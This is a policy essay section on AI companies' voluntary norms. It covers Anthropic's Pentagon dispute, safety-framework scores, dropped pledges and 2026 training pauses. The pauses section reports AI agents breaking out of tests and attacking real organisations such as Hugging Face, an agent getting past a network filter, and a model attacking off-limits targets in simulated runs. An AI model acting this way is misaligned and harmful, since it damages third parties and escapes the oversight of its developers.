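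AI researchers had similarly objected more to weapons than to other military work. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a 2019 survey of 524 machine learning researchers. Most opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but far fewer objected to work on military logistics. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology surveyed about 160 American AI professionals around the same time, and most felt positive or neutral about Pentagon-funded projects. They were more willing to work on projects with humanitarian uses. Both surveys predate ChatGPT and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and neither shows what people would do if they could lose their jobs for refusing.

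### Anthropic and the Department of War

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the hardest test so far of a limit on military use. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how it began. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's model, since 2024. The usage policy for this work allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two.

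Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, an objection that a better model might remove. His objection to surveillance was different. He argued that AI makes possible surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so requiring only that its use be lawful was too weak a limit.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed in early March.

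The department justified the designation in a four-page memorandum, warning that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the department has deployed it, and the government did not rebut this. The limits on military use existed only in the contract.

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the department had relied on two laws, and the courts reached opposite results.

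| | California, 27 August 2026 | Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Whose sabotage or manipulation counts | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the department acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | The government's measures were unlawful | The department may exclude Claude from its supply chain |

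In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process. She pointed out that the day after the designation, Emil Michael, the department's research chief, had told Amodei "we are very close here" on a contract, which suggests that he did not fear sabotage.

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit ruled for the department by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that Anthropic does build some restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The California order describes one such case, in which a health agency was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic helped to fix the problem. The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation. It noted that Anthropic had called for limits on AI for years without losing any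 government work, and that the department acted only when the negotiations failed, according to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), which reproduces that part of the opinion.

The rulings can both stand because the second law defines risk more broadly. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying the question is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a supplier that openly enforces its limits is not the kind of risk the law covers, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

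Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could apply to every government contractor, as The Vanguard USA reports in *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. Meanwhile the department may keep Claude out of its own work, but the rest of the government may use it, and so may contractors in their other business.

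Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the department's position. He writes for a think tank close to the Trump administration and supported the department in the Washington case. He argues that commanders can't be sure what a product will do if its supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. The concern is reasonable, since a system might not respond in the middle of an operation. It is a good reason to choose another supplier, which both courts agree the department may do, but a weaker reason to forbid every defence contractor from dealing with Anthropic at all.

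### What the refusal cost and what rivals did

Anthropic told the California court that the measures, if reinstated, would cut its revenue from defence-related customers by at least half and its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. It could probably survive that, since Reuters reported in August, citing one source, that its annualised revenue had passed $65 billion. Anthropic also had a model the government wanted. In April, during the court cases, officials were discussing how agencies could use Mythos, its restricted model. A smaller company, or one that depended on defence contracts, would have found it much harder to refuse.

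The Pentagon could still get AI from other companies after Anthropic refused. Hegseth had told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised the same concerns, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September officials were planning to move all classified work off Claude by October.

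OpenAI says it kept similar limits. Under the principles it published in July, its contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and automated high-stakes decisions, as Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports. If those limits are as strict as they sound, the department accepted from OpenAI roughly what it had refused from Anthropic. But the contract language that OpenAI published in February was narrower. It barred the military from using OpenAI's system to direct autonomous weapons independently only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, so the department could change the limit by changing its policy. Amodei called the safeguards in the deal "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff, but as a competitor he was not a neutral judge.

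Employees were more united than their employers. A group of OpenAI and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Their companies kept selling to the Pentagon, but OpenAI evidently felt it had to present its deal as having limits too. The norm against autonomous killing therefore affected how OpenAI described its contract, and perhaps what the contract said, but it did not stop the company from taking a competitor's place.

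### Promises to the White House and in Seoul

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight promises to the Biden White House, and nine more companies joined by July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect the models' weights and share information about risks. The promises were meant to last until regulations covered the same issues.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on their wording. For each of the 16 companies, they looked for evidence the company itself had made public by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately, agreed on about three quarters, and settled the rest with their colleagues.

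| Company or group | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% each |
| Average of all 16 | 53% |
| Apple | 13% |

The companies scored lowest on their promise to protect model weights. The paper gives the average as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another. Only the first fits its other figures, which show that 11 companies scored zero and none of the other five scored above two thirds. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had shared non-public information with the government. The best result, 92 per cent, was for marking AI-made images and sound, but half of the companies made no such models and got the points automatically.

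These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. Most of the promises did not require companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to describe how it guards its model weights. But a company got credit for any step that fitted a promise, even if its other actions undermined that promise. Meta, for instance, got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although its encrypted messaging hides abuse from investigators.

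The study also can't show that the promises changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent and the eight that followed in September 2023 averaged 45 per cent, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the promises better. The same selection effect complicates research on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it is harder to deal with here because almost every leading American developer signed, which leaves hardly any non-signatories for comparison.

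Companies went further at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen of them, and later four more, agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below limits they would set themselves. By late 2025, 12 of the 20 had published a framework.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored those 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that adopted the best practice from the 12 on every criterion would have scored 52 per cent. Hardly any of the companies set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or specified the level of capability at which they would stop development, which makes it difficult to tell when a company has broken its promise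 about intolerable risks. The criteria are demanding, and aviation has had a century to develop its methods, so a low score doesn't mean that a company is reckless.

Outsiders have more success holding developers to promises that have a date. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking a promise because Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March but published details of its safety tests only weeks later. Google said it had kept its commitments. It had tested the model, and the dispute was about when it had to publish the results.

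### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks in September 2023, promising to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported that under the new version, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic instead promised to publish roadmaps of its planned safety work and reports on its models' risks. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that stopping while others carried on would not help anyone.

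The revision took effect on the day Hegseth delivered his ultimatum, but the timing alone doesn't show that the two were connected. That week, Anthropic dropped a promise about its own research but refused to drop a limit on what its customers could do. It lost one large customer by refusing, and it might have lost its place among the leading developers if it had kept the promise.

Anthropic has a fair argument. If a careful developer stops and its rivals don't, the most advanced models will come from companies that care less about safety, and the careful developer will have little influence over them. A company is also more likely to keep a less demanding promise. But under the new condition, the promise no longer applies in a close race, which is when developers cut the most corners in Armstrong and colleagues' racing model. Anthropic also judges for itself how large its lead is.

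OpenAI had made a similar exception in April 2025, when it said it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If every developer sets such a condition, one careless company can give all the others grounds to relax their safeguards.

### The pauses of 2026

Both companies nevertheless stopped some of their work a few months later. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found that roughly 700 of about 1,200 agents took part. Ten days after OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April.

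| Announced or reported | Company | What came before | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI | It could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical level of cyber risk | Internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls | Until the work met them |
| 18 August | OpenAI | The attack on Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
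| 18 August | OpenAI | The same | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August |
| 31 August | Anthropic | The three break-ins | External cyber tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training |
| 25 September | OpenAI | An agent in training got past a network filter on 20 September | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | No end date given |
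| 28 September | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests | The model's public release, planned for October | Shelved |

Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, is the stage at which models learn to act as agents. Accounts of the September pause differ. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI's report tied the pause to the agent that got past the filter and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents probed American government websites.

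Most of these decisions followed an incident, so they look more like product recalls than decisions to keep to a limit set in advance. Two fit the idea of a caution norm better. In early August OpenAI restricted work on Astra because of what the model might be able to do, a level of risk its framework had already named. In September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests, before any public release.

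Legal and commercial pressure could also explain those two decisions. The Federal Trade Commission had been investigating AI developers for weeks, and Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack in September. OpenAI was also trying to raise at least $30 billion, according to Bloomberg, and investors would not welcome a model that attacks other people's computers. A company that fears lawsuits may behave just like one that feels bound by a norm. The two would act differently only if caution cost more than an accident, and in September 2026 an accident would have been very expensive for OpenAI.

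The shorter pauses also set developers back only slightly. If the length of tasks that AI can do doubles every four months, as several recent estimates suggest, a developer that stops completely for two weeks ends up about 8 per cent behind where it would have been. A six-month stop would leave it with about a third of the capability it would have had, and no leading company is known to have accepted such a setback. OpenAI's September pause could become a stronger test because it had no fixed end, but OpenAI kept selling the models it had already released.

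Competitors did not stop when it did. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and on 30 September Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, though only a restricted group could use it at first. Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. Agents from two companies had broken out of their tests in much the same way. Yet each company acted on its own problems, and none is known to have paused because another had found a danger that its own models might share.

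### Calls to slow down together

Amodei proposed a joint approach on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He suggested three steps: evaluators from outside organisations working inside each company, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did. Employees at AI companies addressed the same subject in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*.

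Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and pledged to match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right", without committing xAI to anything. Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down as a whole. Within days, President Trump dismissed the idea of guardrails, saying that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

The responses roughly match the companies' competitive positions. Anthropic and OpenAI had the highest-scoring models on Artificial Analysis's index that month, and a general slowdown would help them keep that lead. Meta was trying to catch up. This gives Amodei's competitors a reason to distrust his argument, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. Anthropic also released a stronger model ten days after the essay appeared.

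Embedded evaluators could reduce that distrust and show developers what precautions their competitors take, which teams in the racing model don't know. An outsider working inside a company can see whether it runs its tests and acts on the results, which competitors can't learn from its publications. How well this works depends on who pays the evaluators, what they may look at, and whether they can publish findings the company dislikes. Even with evaluators in place, competitors who agree to release products more slowly may break antitrust law unless the government allows it.

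The employees who signed the letter have a different kind of influence. In 2018 Google gave in to employee protests partly because it needed the protesters. But they wanted only one company to drop one contract. To slow a whole industry, employees would have to act at several companies at once, since anyone who resigns can be replaced or go to work for another company.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor could check what Wang and colleagues had to infer from companies' websites, which is one improvement on the promises of 2023. The accord sets no pace for development, and on the day of the signing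 Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI. Anthropic signed four days after an appeals court upheld the company's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain.

On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". The more forceful steps that autumn came from California. Broadband Breakfast reports that on 20 October OpenAI wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom supporting compulsory shutdown controls and annual independent audits. On 16 November the state's attorney general sued OpenAI over how it tests its models. The company called the suit unfair.

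### Laws, audits and voluntary norms

Google's deleted list and Anthropic's dropped pledge are the best evidence for replacing voluntary norms with law. As far as anyone can tell, both companies meant their commitments, but they gave them up when keeping them became a competitive disadvantage. A law would bind competitors too, so a careful company would lose less by complying. It would also reach developers that ignore the norm, such as Apple, which scored 13 per cent on its White House promises without any penalty.

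Companies also report on themselves, another weakness that outside audits can address. The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra before its release with the cyber filters switched off. In 29 per cent of simulated runs, the model attacked targets that it had been told to leave alone or that were outside its task, compared with 6 per cent for the previous model. A company that found the same result might not have disclosed it. Wang and colleagues recommend that future promises be specific, fit each company's role and be publicly checkable, and audits need all three as well. For example, an auditor cannot judge whether a company has "empowered" its safety team until someone defines the term.

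Defenders of voluntary norms reply that such laws would have been hard to write without them. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. New York's version takes effect in January 2027. Developers had invented these frameworks themselves, and legislators could see that they worked in practice. Norms may also create support for a law, because a company that already pays for testing has an interest in making its competitors pay too. This may be one reason OpenAI called for compulsory national rules in September.

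This route has the weakness that Rabitz found in nuclear safety, where governments turned the industry's standards into law without making them much stricter. A law that requires a company to follow its own framework is only as strict as that framework. In February, Anthropic was able to drop its pledge to pause without breaking California's law, because the law lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and explains why. Voluntary norms therefore make a law easier to pass, and such a law makes the norms harder to break secretly, but companies can still weaken them openly.

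Compulsory rules also depend on the government being more cautious than the companies. In the dispute over Claude, the government punished the company for refusing to remove the limit. If the Washington ruling stands, a supplier that insists on limits beyond the law risks exclusion from defence work, and others will consider that before writing their own limits. Congress could settle the matter by deciding what the armed forces may do with AI, whoever supplies it. OpenAI says it would support such a law for the riskiest military uses.
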